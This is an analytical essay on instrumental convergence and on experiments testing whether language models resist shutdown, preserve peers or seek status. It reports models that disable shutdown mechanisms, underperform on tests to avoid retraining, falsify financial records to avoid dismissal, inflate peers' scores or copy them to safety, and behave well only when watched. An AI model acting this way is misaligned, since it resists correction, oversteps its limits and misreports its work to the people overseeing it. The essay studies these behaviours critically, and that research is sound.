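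Survival is a special case. Once an agent stops existing, the only lottery left is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can choose others as well.

Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation. Suppose the warehouse manager orders a shutdown, and the agent stays on but does nothing. The stock may be the same as if it had obeyed, but the manager now has a disobedient agent. Gallow argues that real decisions are always like this, because different acts have different possible consequences, and an agent may care about the difference. An agent that cares about obeying can get something from shutdown that it can't get by staying on, so neither option includes all the possible outcomes of the other.

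Most real choices involve trade-offs of this sort, which is why Tarsney asks whether some broader measure could rank every pair of options by power. He proves that none can, if the ranking is also supposed to predict which option a random agent will prefer. Imagine that a council will choose one of four sites for a port, and an agent can take one of two roles:

| Role | What the agent can do | Chance of a good site if three of the four are good | Chance of a good site if only one is good |
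|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Remove one site, after which the council draws lots among the other three | 1 | 1/3 |
| Backing | Raise one site's chance to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent should take the veto if it is easy to please and the backing role if it is hard to please. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't say which role it will prefer, so calling either role "more powerful" would not help predict its choice.

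The problem largely disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. That is the best possible position whatever the agent wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and it would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much to seek it. In a world more like today's, even the most powerful people have no realistic chance of either, and seeking power is risky. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

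An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for that power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way.

### From useful to pursued

Even if power is useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it. Gallow notes that a billion dollars would probably help him get what he wants, but he is not going to try to become a billionaire, because he might fail and he would rather have the time it would take.

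The small example can include such costs. Let the utilities be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that resisting shutdown costs the agent an amount $c$. A random agent will then resist with probability

$$P(\text{resist}) = 1 - c - \frac{1-c^{\,n+1}}{n+1}$$

With nine outcomes open, 90% of random agents resist if resisting carries no penalty, 70% if the penalty is 0.2, and 40% if it is 0.5. For a penalty of $c$, opening more outcomes cannot raise the share above $1-c$.

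Some people have told Gallow that costs would be low for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so the claim assumes we know what a superintelligence would want. He is right about some costs, such as disobeying, which is a cost only to an agent that dislikes it. But a more capable agent would usually carry out a plan faster and with less risk of failure, whatever it wanted.

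Gallow also found that random desires favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's present desires, and acts that allow more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better cognition. If anything, he thinks, an agent that improves its own mind leaves more to chance, because it doesn't know what it will choose afterwards. The biases he did find can be small. In one example with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

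To show that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive, Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same decision again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play. But the example works only because the safe option ends the game. In an ordinary shutdown, being turned off ends the agent's choices, so the third bias favours staying on. Gallow accepts that the two desires can favour the same option in particular decisions.

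Thorstad separates three claims: that a goal would be useful to agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He has many uses for money and hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to explain why AI agents would care so little about these things.

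The usual explanation is that training can produce the wrong goals. Thorstad discusses an agent rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked dry, which put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He replies that these were very simple systems, whereas a language model understands what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why that would be wrong. This refusal is weak evidence about the model's motives, because a model can identify what people want without having the same goals, and answering a hypothetical question is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task.

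Tarsney's exception offers a better reply to Thorstad. An agent with scruples like those of the law-abiding professor may still set them aside if the prize is large enough and the risk small enough, and near-absolute power would be the largest prize there is. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. But the exception doesn't settle how strong an agent's scruples would be, and Tarsney makes no claim about that. Resistance to shutdown is easier to predict, because an agent could delay its shutdown by an hour to finish an order without wanting to rule anyone.

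Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument goes wrong in claiming that resources would be useful for almost any goal. The argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts of them "promotes" almost any goal, and philosophers disagree about what that means. On one common view, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but it is hard to say what the act should be compared with. The natural baseline, doing nothing, fails when doing nothing is itself what promotes the goal. For example, a job applicant who would annoy the employer by getting in touch can promote the goal of being hired by doing nothing, but doing nothing can't make success more probable than doing nothing does. Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative.

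This makes the argument about resources less alarming. Almost any agent would do better with extreme resources than with none, but that matters only if those are its only options, and people could give it a moderate amount. Sharadin gives the example of a man called Brett, who will probably do better at getting whatever he wants by eating people than by eating poison. That makes Brett dangerous only if he has nothing else to eat. A general reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class has a reason to avoid having a million.

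Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world more like what the agent wants. This view doesn't help the argument either, since giving another dollar to a millionaire who wants gum brings the world no closer to one in which he has it.

The obvious reply is that some goals have no end point. An agent calculating digits of pi could always use another computer. Sharadin grants that such an agent might be dangerous, but says nobody has shown that most agents would have goals of this kind. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. Taking over a country's power stations is harder than renting a few computers, and failure could be much worse, so renting may produce more digits. Another possible reply is that an agent with a simple goal could keep using resources to become slightly more certain that it had succeeded, but this would be a very weak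 reason, and almost any drawback could outweigh it.

Comparing specific alternatives is much less of a problem for the argument that agents would preserve themselves. When a manager is about to switch an agent off, the agent can either stay on or shut down. If its task is unfinished and nobody else will do it, staying on makes success more likely.

### Keeping the same goals

People may switch an agent off to retrain it, so an agent that wants to keep its goals may also resist shutdown. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In his example, an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. The agent keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes. If the utilities of these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, it will keep its desires with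 probability 2/3, by the same arithmetic as in the shutdown example.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. They say instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and not ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. An agent that abandons a goal will stop taking the means to it, but by then it no longer has the goal, so it never neglects a goal it has. They do not deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

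In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic used a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic argued that Marian is irrational if she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue at that moment and knowingly prevents it. Southan answered this kind of objection by arguing that an agent can foresee the failure and still treat it as irrelevant, because it will not have the goal when the failure happens.

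Another participant in the discussion showed that the answer depends on how an agent evaluates the future. It could maximise either of these sums:

$$\operatorname{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \operatorname{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

In the first, the agent judges each future state of the world, $s_t$, by its current values, $V_{t_0}$. In the second, it judges each state by the values it will have at that time, $V_t$. Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips a day, and tonight it can switch to wanting and making ten cakes a day instead. Over today and tomorrow, an agent of the first kind scores keeping its goal at 20 and switching at 10, so it resists the change. An agent of the second kind scores both at 20, so it is indifferent.

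The second kind of agent would readily replace its goal with one that was trivially easy to satisfy, which would make it useless as a worker. That gives developers a practical reason to build the first kind, and Southan agreed that advanced systems might plausibly evaluate the future the way the first kind does. But he objected that this is an extra assumption about the agent, so rationality alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will protect its goals.

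The timing argument does not apply to shutdown for an agent of the first kind. Such an agent would count tomorrow's empty shelves as a loss, even though it would be off by then and have no goals to neglect.

### A reason without fear

An agent with no survival instinct can therefore have a reason to stay on, but only if its goal concerns what happens after the planned shutdown and it judges that future by its current goal. It must also expect a worse result without its work, and expect that it could resist shutdown successfully without unacceptable drawbacks. Finally, it must not care more about something else, such as obeying the manager.

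Under these conditions, the warehouse agent's reason to avoid shutdown is quite unlike a fear of death, because it gets stronger as the backlog grows and disappears once the work is done. Developers can also try to remove this reason, for instance by giving an agent tasks that end before the shutdown, or try to outweigh it. Tarsney points out that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might not seek it even when power would serve its other goals.

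## Whether language models try to preserve themselves

An objection to shutdown could come from a final goal, an instrumental goal, an imitated disposition, or a habit that training rewarded. Experiments on language models help distinguish these four explanations and also suggest a fifth, that the model misunderstood what people wanted.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen language models were given a simple task and a shutdown mechanism that would stop them before they finished. In one version, a model working through maths problems is told that asking for the next one will shut it down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the mechanism and carried on. Even when the instructions explicitly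 forbade interference, some models interfered in up to 97% of trials.

The rates varied greatly between models and with how clearly and strongly the instruction to allow shutdown was worded. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. This is hard to explain if the models were weighing their own survival against the instruction, since the instruction was the same in both places.

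The models resisted in order to complete a task, so the results are equally consistent with self-preservation as an instrumental goal and with a trained habit of finishing tasks.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The investigators ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the investigators told the model | Runs in which it complied |
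|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the middle of the task | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| No priority stated, but shutdown comes only after the task is done | 100% |

The first two figures overstate the model's resistance to shutdown. Google DeepMind counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, so a model that tried to submit its answers early failed, as did one that tampered with the shutdown. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in every run of the last three versions.

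The last two rows are good evidence that these models had no strong wish to survive for its own sake. Such a wish should have appeared when the model faced deletion or had no work left to protect. Gemini's written reasoning also supports this. In the runs where it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. The investigators attributed this to confusion about which of two orders took priority.

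Schlatter's team at Palisade Research, a safety organisation, had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, which did not completely remove the resistance. Google DeepMind's researchers tested Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than their own. They accept that the models might have a mild preference for self-preservation, but think the experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

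A critic replied in the comments that a clear order could stop the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it. On this view, the model recognises that staying on would help with its task but currently cares more about following instructions. Developers could not rely on such orders, because they would have to forbid every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the investigators answered that the results required only "narrow" instrumental reasoning, in which the model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt one particular task. The investigator did not consider them evidence that the model had a general tendency to preserve itself. The critic saw no real difference, because a goal becomes convergent by being useful for many particular tasks.

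The critic is right that a model may still have made an inference even if it was overridden. But both sides can explain the results without a survival instinct. They disagree about how much to worry that models have an instrumental reason to preserve themselves, when a single clear sentence can outweigh that reason today.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Propensity Inference* that a model that always complies with shutdown may instead be doing so because it is reluctant to interfere with procedures that people have set up. Such a model could still protect itself from a threat that looked nothing like a shutdown procedure. To distinguish this reluctance from indifference to survival, the researchers suggest comparing how often a model interferes when interfering would save it and when it would achieve nothing.

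### How much the scenario contributes

A model can also appear to be protecting itself when it has misunderstood what the user wants. Gerson and Aditya's *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* examines a test in which a model reads that scoring above 50% in arithmetic will prevent its deployment and lead to training that removes knowledge. DeepSeek R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. R1's reasoning often quoted a line about determining whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. After Gerson and Aditya made the user's intent clearer, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3.

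None of the four explanations is needed for runs in which the model was trying to follow instructions. This interpretation is still somewhat uncertain, because the revised documents were longer and marked the threat as something models should ignore or had no need to see, so the models may have paid less attention to it.

Strong wording about goals has a similar effect. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing. A later study, *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to sabotage something. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and in many of these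 they were playing a role too enthusiastically or pursuing a goal too hard. Playing a role is imitation, while pursuing a goal too hard could be instrumental reasoning or a trained habit. The rate tended to fall close to zero when the scenarios were more realistic and contained fewer nudges.

Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, separated such influences more systematically. They varied 12 features independently across 11 scenarios and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. In one scenario, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The four features with the largest effects were a stated goal, a conflict between the AI's goal and people's goals, an instruction not to do things people would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently. A threat to the AI,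 also one of the 12 features, had a smaller effect than any of these.

What the model was trying to achieve affected its behaviour more than whether it was in danger, which suggests that self-preservation was an instrumental goal rather than a final one. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that a stated goal and a conflict of goals each raised the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. This does not show that the models reasoned their way to misbehaviour, since a conflict might only have made the opportunity more noticeable.

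Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in their first scenarios, and had to adjust them until some appeared. Such adjustments are common in the field and can mislead. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The rate of misbehaviour will probably drop even if the threat made no difference, because they selected the version with the threat for its unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

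### Judging one's own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preservation by checking whether a model's advice changed with its role. They gave the model the test scores of an old AI system and a slightly better new one, and asked whether to replace the old system. The model answered once as the old system and once as the new one. Its self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which it recommended keeping the old system when answering as the old system, but replacing it when answering as the new one.

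The rate exceeded 40% in 13 of 23 models. Models warned of switching costs when cast as the old system, but dismissed the same costs when cast as its replacement. This contradiction was most common when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which made a self-serving answer easier to justify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 61.3%, so one version's result doesn't reliably predict the next version's.

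No task would go unfinished here, which makes an instrumental goal less likely. The old system may resist because it wants to survive, but it could also be imitating people, who often defend their own jobs and promote themselves for new ones. When Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge as outsiders, their verdicts were closer to those of the new system. This suggests that most of the distortion came from the threatened role, which is consistent with either explanation.

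The effect of reasoning fits imitation better. A version of Qwen3-30B that answers immediately had a rate of 77%, against 33% for a version that reasons first. More thought should have helped the models if they were deliberately pursuing survival. Telling the models to accept replacement reduced the two rates to 32% and 3%, while describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system reduced them to 68% and 17%.

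A model can have a low rate of self-preservation without showing good judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any challenger replace it, including some with worse results.

Other evidence for imitation concerns only what models write. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that 10 of 12 models used more self-preservation language when given longer prompts, and interprets this as imitation of human writing about survival. The interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the models' training data, so it did not test this explanation directly.

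### Models under pressure

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models each act as a company's financial manager and warned them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the two profitable years correctly. Three loss-making years followed, and in the last one each model invented a profit in two to four of its five runs. Some also altered the underlying records.

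Five runs per model is a small sample, and comparing good years with bad ones cannot distinguish trying to keep the job from reluctance to give the board bad news. Human managers have falsified accounts for both reasons, and the models' training data presumably includes many such cases.

Lu and colleagues gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas in which they had to choose between behaving ethically and avoiding shutdown. Each model had to state a thought for the user and an "inner" thought that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat made the self-preserving choice in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. This gap is less alarming than it looks, because asking a model for secret thoughts that may differ from its public ones is close to asking it to play a two-faced character. Lu and colleagues do not claim to have found what the models really think.

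A follow-up with three smaller models is more informative. In Qwen3-8B, stressing the importance of the model's mission raised the share of risky choices from 8.2% to 46.4%, compared with 14.6% for stressing its value to society and 17.5% for stressing long-term benefits. Stressing the mission also had the largest effect in the other two models, though the increases were much smaller. This supports the view that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, but the text about the mission also told the model that shutdown would make it "useless".

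Lu and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation. Strengthening it made risky choices more common, and weakening it made them rarer. The pattern therefore seems to influence behaviour, but it could come from a goal or from a character the model is playing.

### Protecting other models

Potter and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz (2026) found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models will also protect one another. They gave a model the job of grading another model or managing its files, where doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. They did not ask it to prevent the shutdown, and told it only about its past interactions with the other model, which they call its peer.

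All the models tested sometimes protected the peer, for instance by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown or moving a copy of it to safety. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Models protected uncooperative peers too, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process.

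Having a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% when a peer was present. The 1% rate is evidence against survival as a strong final goal, and the increase suggests that the peer gave the model a new reason to stay on. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that if it were shut down, its peer would "lose its partner". It is hard to say whether that is an instrumental reason or an imitation of stories about friendship.

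The team offers several possible explanations: role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve. The first two are forms of imitation, the third is a side effect of what training rewarded, and the last would be a final goal. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know which is right. She added that their prompts, unlike those in the earlier blackmail tests, did not stress the importance of the task.

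A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found an effect in the same direction as the original in most scenarios for five of the models, but the size of the effect was less consistent. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original team also got different results for Gemini 3 Flash when it repeated its own experiment.

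The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is consistent with an overextended concern about harm, or with imitation of people who cover for their colleagues, and is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs. Confusion probably doesn't explain the behavior of at least one model, Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the runs where it misbehaved, its reasoning included an acknowledgment of the conflict with its instructions and a justification.

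To find out where the tendency came from, the replication tracked one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of its later training. The total rate of misbehaviour hardly changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%), although the model copied its peer to safety less often and more often behaved well only when watched. In this model, at least, the tendency must therefore have come from pre-training or from the first stage, which trained it on example answers.

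### Training a model to argue for its survival

Developers can also train self-preservation into a model directly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on single answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. They then tested it in 36 longer conversations about events such as shutdown and replacement, and a second model scored each conversation for self-preservation from 1 to 10.

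The trait carried over most strongly when the example answers gave explicit first-person reasons for continuing. In one conversation, the model ran a university help desk during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that the university leave the model available, citing its accumulated experience. The judge scored this 8 out of 10. The model advocated for itself, but it did not refuse to work or deceive anyone.

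The obvious explanation is that the model imitated the examples it learned from. But the experiment also shows how a model with no evolutionary history could come to treat its own continuation as worth defending. It is less clear whether this amounts to a final goal, because the model defended itself largely by pointing to the work that would suffer. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of including reasons, since even the weaker examples gave practical arguments for keeping the model.

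Training can also have this effect unintentionally. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that 67% of 64 training sets, most of them selected for some other side effect, made a small model more inclined to resist shutdown. This may be because the model became more willing to engage with questions it had previously met with stock refusals.

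### When a model suspects a test

All these experiments are simulations, and models sometimes detect this. Google DeepMind examined the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply with shutdown. Without a warning, the model raised the possibility in 33% of these runs that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but the model raised this possibility in 89% of them. A model that treats a shutdown as a puzzle may try to solve it, which would make the measured resistance too high.

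A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make the measured rate of self-preservation too low. When Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its self-preservation rate fell from 33% to 20%. The rate did not fall in the version that answers immediately. Researchers cannot apply a standard correction because the error differs between models and may even change direction.

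This affects the evidence for every explanation. A model that wanted to survive, for its own sake or to finish a task, would have a reason to appear obedient while people were deciding whether to keep it. A model that imitates might act rebellious or loyal, depending on what the scenario seems to call for, and one that had learned in training to please a grader might give the answer it thought the grader wanted. Even the perfect compliance of models facing deletion is less reassuring if they did not believe the threat.

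Realistic settings help only partly. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz team repeated one of its scenarios with software that companies use to run agents, and Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer to safety, though the peer's predicament was still invented. By contrast, Lindner and colleagues found less sabotage as scenarios became more realistic and contained fewer nudges. If Gemini models had been hiding a tendency to sabotage whenever they recognised a test, they should have sabotaged more as the scenarios became more convincing.

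## Status: what it is and whether an agent would want it

Someone can want to survive without caring about rank, as a hermit might, or put rank ahead of survival, as people have done by fighting duels over insults. So whether an AI agent resists shutdown is only weak evidence of whether it would seek status.

Status is rank in the esteem or deference of others. It is easy to confuse with power, wealth, reputation or approval. On a hospital ward, the surgeon whom colleagues admire most has the highest status, but the manager who sets her budget may have more power, and a junior nurse with an inheritance may have more wealth. Reputation is what people believe about someone, for example that she is careful or always late. Approval is a favourable attitude to a person or to something she has done.

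Everyone can have a good reputation and plenty of approval at the same time. All five surgeons on a ward could be known for careful work, and every patient could approve of their own surgeon. But if colleagues rank the five from first to fifth, one surgeon can move up only if another moves down. A surgeon who climbs from fourth to second pushes two others down one place each. Economists call rank a positional good.

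Agents that want status are therefore bound to have rivals, whereas Tarsney's friends could all have absolute power over their pizza as long as they liked the same toppings. People reduce the conflict by competing at different things. The ward's fourth-best surgeon may be the best cellist in an amateur orchestra, and her colleagues won't mind her being the best if they don't play.

### Dominance and prestige

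People gain status mainly through dominance, where others defer because they fear the consequences of refusing, and prestige, where others defer freely out of admiration. A gang leader relies mostly on dominance and a great violinist on prestige, though a boss can be both feared and admired.

In *Social status part 2/2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the brain has separate innate drives to feel liked or admired and to feel feared, each much stronger in some people than in others. This distinction limits the testosterone argument, because LeCun and Zador's example of male elephants involves fighting for dominance, and an agent with no urge to dominate might still want admiration.

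The existence of hierarchies doesn't show whether people want status for its own sake or only for what it brings. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) cites research showing that hierarchies form within minutes in small groups and return even in organisations that try to do without them. But people who wanted only the benefits of status would form hierarchies too, because a hierarchy helps a group to coordinate and high rank usually brings more freedom and resources.

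Evidence that people want status for its own sake is stronger in cases where status brings little or no practical benefit. In non-industrial societies, men with high status tend to have more children, whether their status comes from strength, hunting, wealth or politics. That link has probably disappeared in modern industrial societies, yet people still compete for rank. Some spend years building a reputation on internet forums where nobody pays them or knows who they are. In a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, about half the respondents preferred earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. The respondents had nothing at stake, and a high relative income also helps people get scarce things, such as a house near a good school. Still, the practical uses of rank don't easily explain all of this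 behaviour.

People may want admiration for its own sake, though, which is slightly different from wanting rank. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, traces much status-seeking to what he calls Approval Reward. When another person is paying attention to us and feels good, our brain treats that as a reward. The effect spreads to absent people, so we also feel good when we imagine a friend or hero thinking well of us. If he is right, most people want to be admired, and they compete for rank because others have only so much admiration to give. He thinks the urge to dominate comes mainly from a different drive.

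### Three tests for wanting status

Suppose an agent translates technical manuals for clients on an online marketplace, and its only final goal is to win contracts. Clients prefer translators with high ratings, so the agent guards its ratings closely and may look as vain about them as a human would. Three tests could distinguish this agent from one that wants status for its own sake.

One test is whether an agent will pay for rank that brings nothing else. The marketplace sells the title of Master Translator for the price of two contracts. Other translators can see the title, but clients never will. Some human translators would buy it, but the contract-seeking agent declines because the title would not win it any contracts.

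Another test of whether an agent wants status is whether it would accept a worse result to avoid being outranked. For example, it might choose between a year in which it wins 40 contracts and its closest rival wins 30, and a year in which it wins 50 and the rival wins 80. If the rival's success won't reduce the work it gets later, the contract-seeking agent will choose the year in which it wins 50.

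A little algebra shows what this choice measures. Let $c$ be the number of contracts the agent wins, and let $h$ be 1 if it finishes ahead of its rival and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent maximises

$$u = c + \beta h$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of contracts the agent would give up to be ahead. The first year is worth $40+\beta$ and the second is worth 50, so the agent prefers the first only if $\beta$ is greater than 10. The contract-seeking agent has a $\beta$ of 0 and prefers the second year, but so would an agent with a $\beta$ of 5. This choice alone therefore can't rule out a weaker desire for rank, and the tester would have to repeat it with a gap of less than 10 contracts.

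The remaining test is whether the agent cares who gets the credit. Suppose it compiles a glossary that many translators adopt, but the marketplace lists someone else as the author. The contract-seeking agent would object only if the credit would have brought in clients. For the same reason, it would accept credit for a rival's glossary as readily as for its own. People often care about credit long after it has stopped being useful. Isaac Newton kept disputing Gottfried Leibniz's claim to have invented calculus for years after Leibniz died.

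An agent could pass any one of these tests without wanting status. A chess program passes a version of the second because its objective is to finish ahead of its opponent, but that objective doesn't involve anyone's esteem. An agent might buy the useless title in case clients see it, or because it is imitating the proud professionals in its training text. The tester has to remove these other reasons and see whether the behaviour continues, as with the warehouse agent and its replacement.

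The contract-seeking agent would also differ from a human translator in everyday matters. It would sell its name and start again under a new one if that paid better. An insult that no client heard would not bother it. On its last contract before closing down, it would lose its reason to work carefully because its ratings would no longer matter, whereas a human translator about to retire may take particular pride in the last job.

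The agent could still compete aggressively. Contracts are limited, so if false reviews of a rival would bring in work, the agent has a reason to write them. High rank can also be an instrumental goal, because clients and colleagues listen to those they look up to.

### Titles and deference between models

Language models respond to rank when someone tells them about it. Barkett's study, a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapted a 1972 experiment on men in the US Air Force. Pairs of men judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, saw each other's answers, and could then change their own. Each man believed that one of them was an officer and the other was enlisted, though both were enlisted. Rank affected who deferred, even though it has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

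Barkett replaced the men with small, older language models, which rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model learned about its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Each row below covers about 500 trials.

| First and second model | Titles | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
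|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

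Titles made a large difference between two copies of the same model, but only when the prompts were explicit about rank. In a pilot study, Barkett gave one partner better credentials and more experience, and the gap in deference was only 6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The gap was 35 points when Barkett used prompts that named a senior expert and a junior trainee and stated whose judgement took precedence. Barkett concludes that the models were following instructions about how to weigh two opinions and lack the human sensitivity to subtler signs of rank.

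Barkett also concludes that real differences in capability outweigh titles, because the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, deferred in about three-quarters of trials whatever its title. But the stronger model deferred just as often unless it had the senior title, and the prompts that Barkett prints do not tell either model what its partner is. A simpler explanation may be that pairing two different models creates more chances to defer. By Barkett's definition, a model can defer only when the two first ratings differ, and two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of one model do.

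Neither finding is evidence about whether models want rank. Barkett assigned the titles, so no model could gain or lose one, or give something up to get one. A junior model that defers shows no more ambition than a new employee who takes a manager's advice, and a senior model that keeps its answer may only be following its prompt. As Barkett acknowledges, the models' training data also probably included accounts of the 1972 experiment and many others like it, so some of the deference could be imitation. An experiment closer to the first test would let a model give up some accuracy in return for a title that brought it no influence.

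### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that opened on 28 January 2026, gave researchers a far larger group to study. AI agents post, comment and vote there, and humans are only supposed to watch. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) examined the forum's first twelve days and found that the top 1% of accounts had received 97% of the upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if every account has the same amount to 1 if a single account has everything, was 0.992 for upvotes received and 0.601 for posts written. The quarter of accounts that started posting earliest averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the quarter that started latest averaged 1.9.

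Early accounts had more time to collect votes and may have had more skilled operators. Such inequality could develop even without those advantages or any ambition. Suppose popular posts are easier to find, so that each post's chance of getting the next vote is proportional to the votes it already has. If one post has two votes and another has one, the first has a two-in-three chance of getting the next vote. Early leads therefore tend to last, even if no author cares about votes. Price and colleagues say their data are consistent with this kind of process and make no claims about what the agents intended.

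Agents with many upvotes did not hold a lasting position either. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ranked the agents for each day by the attention they received, giving more weight to attention from influential agents. The leaders kept changing, and no stable elite formed.

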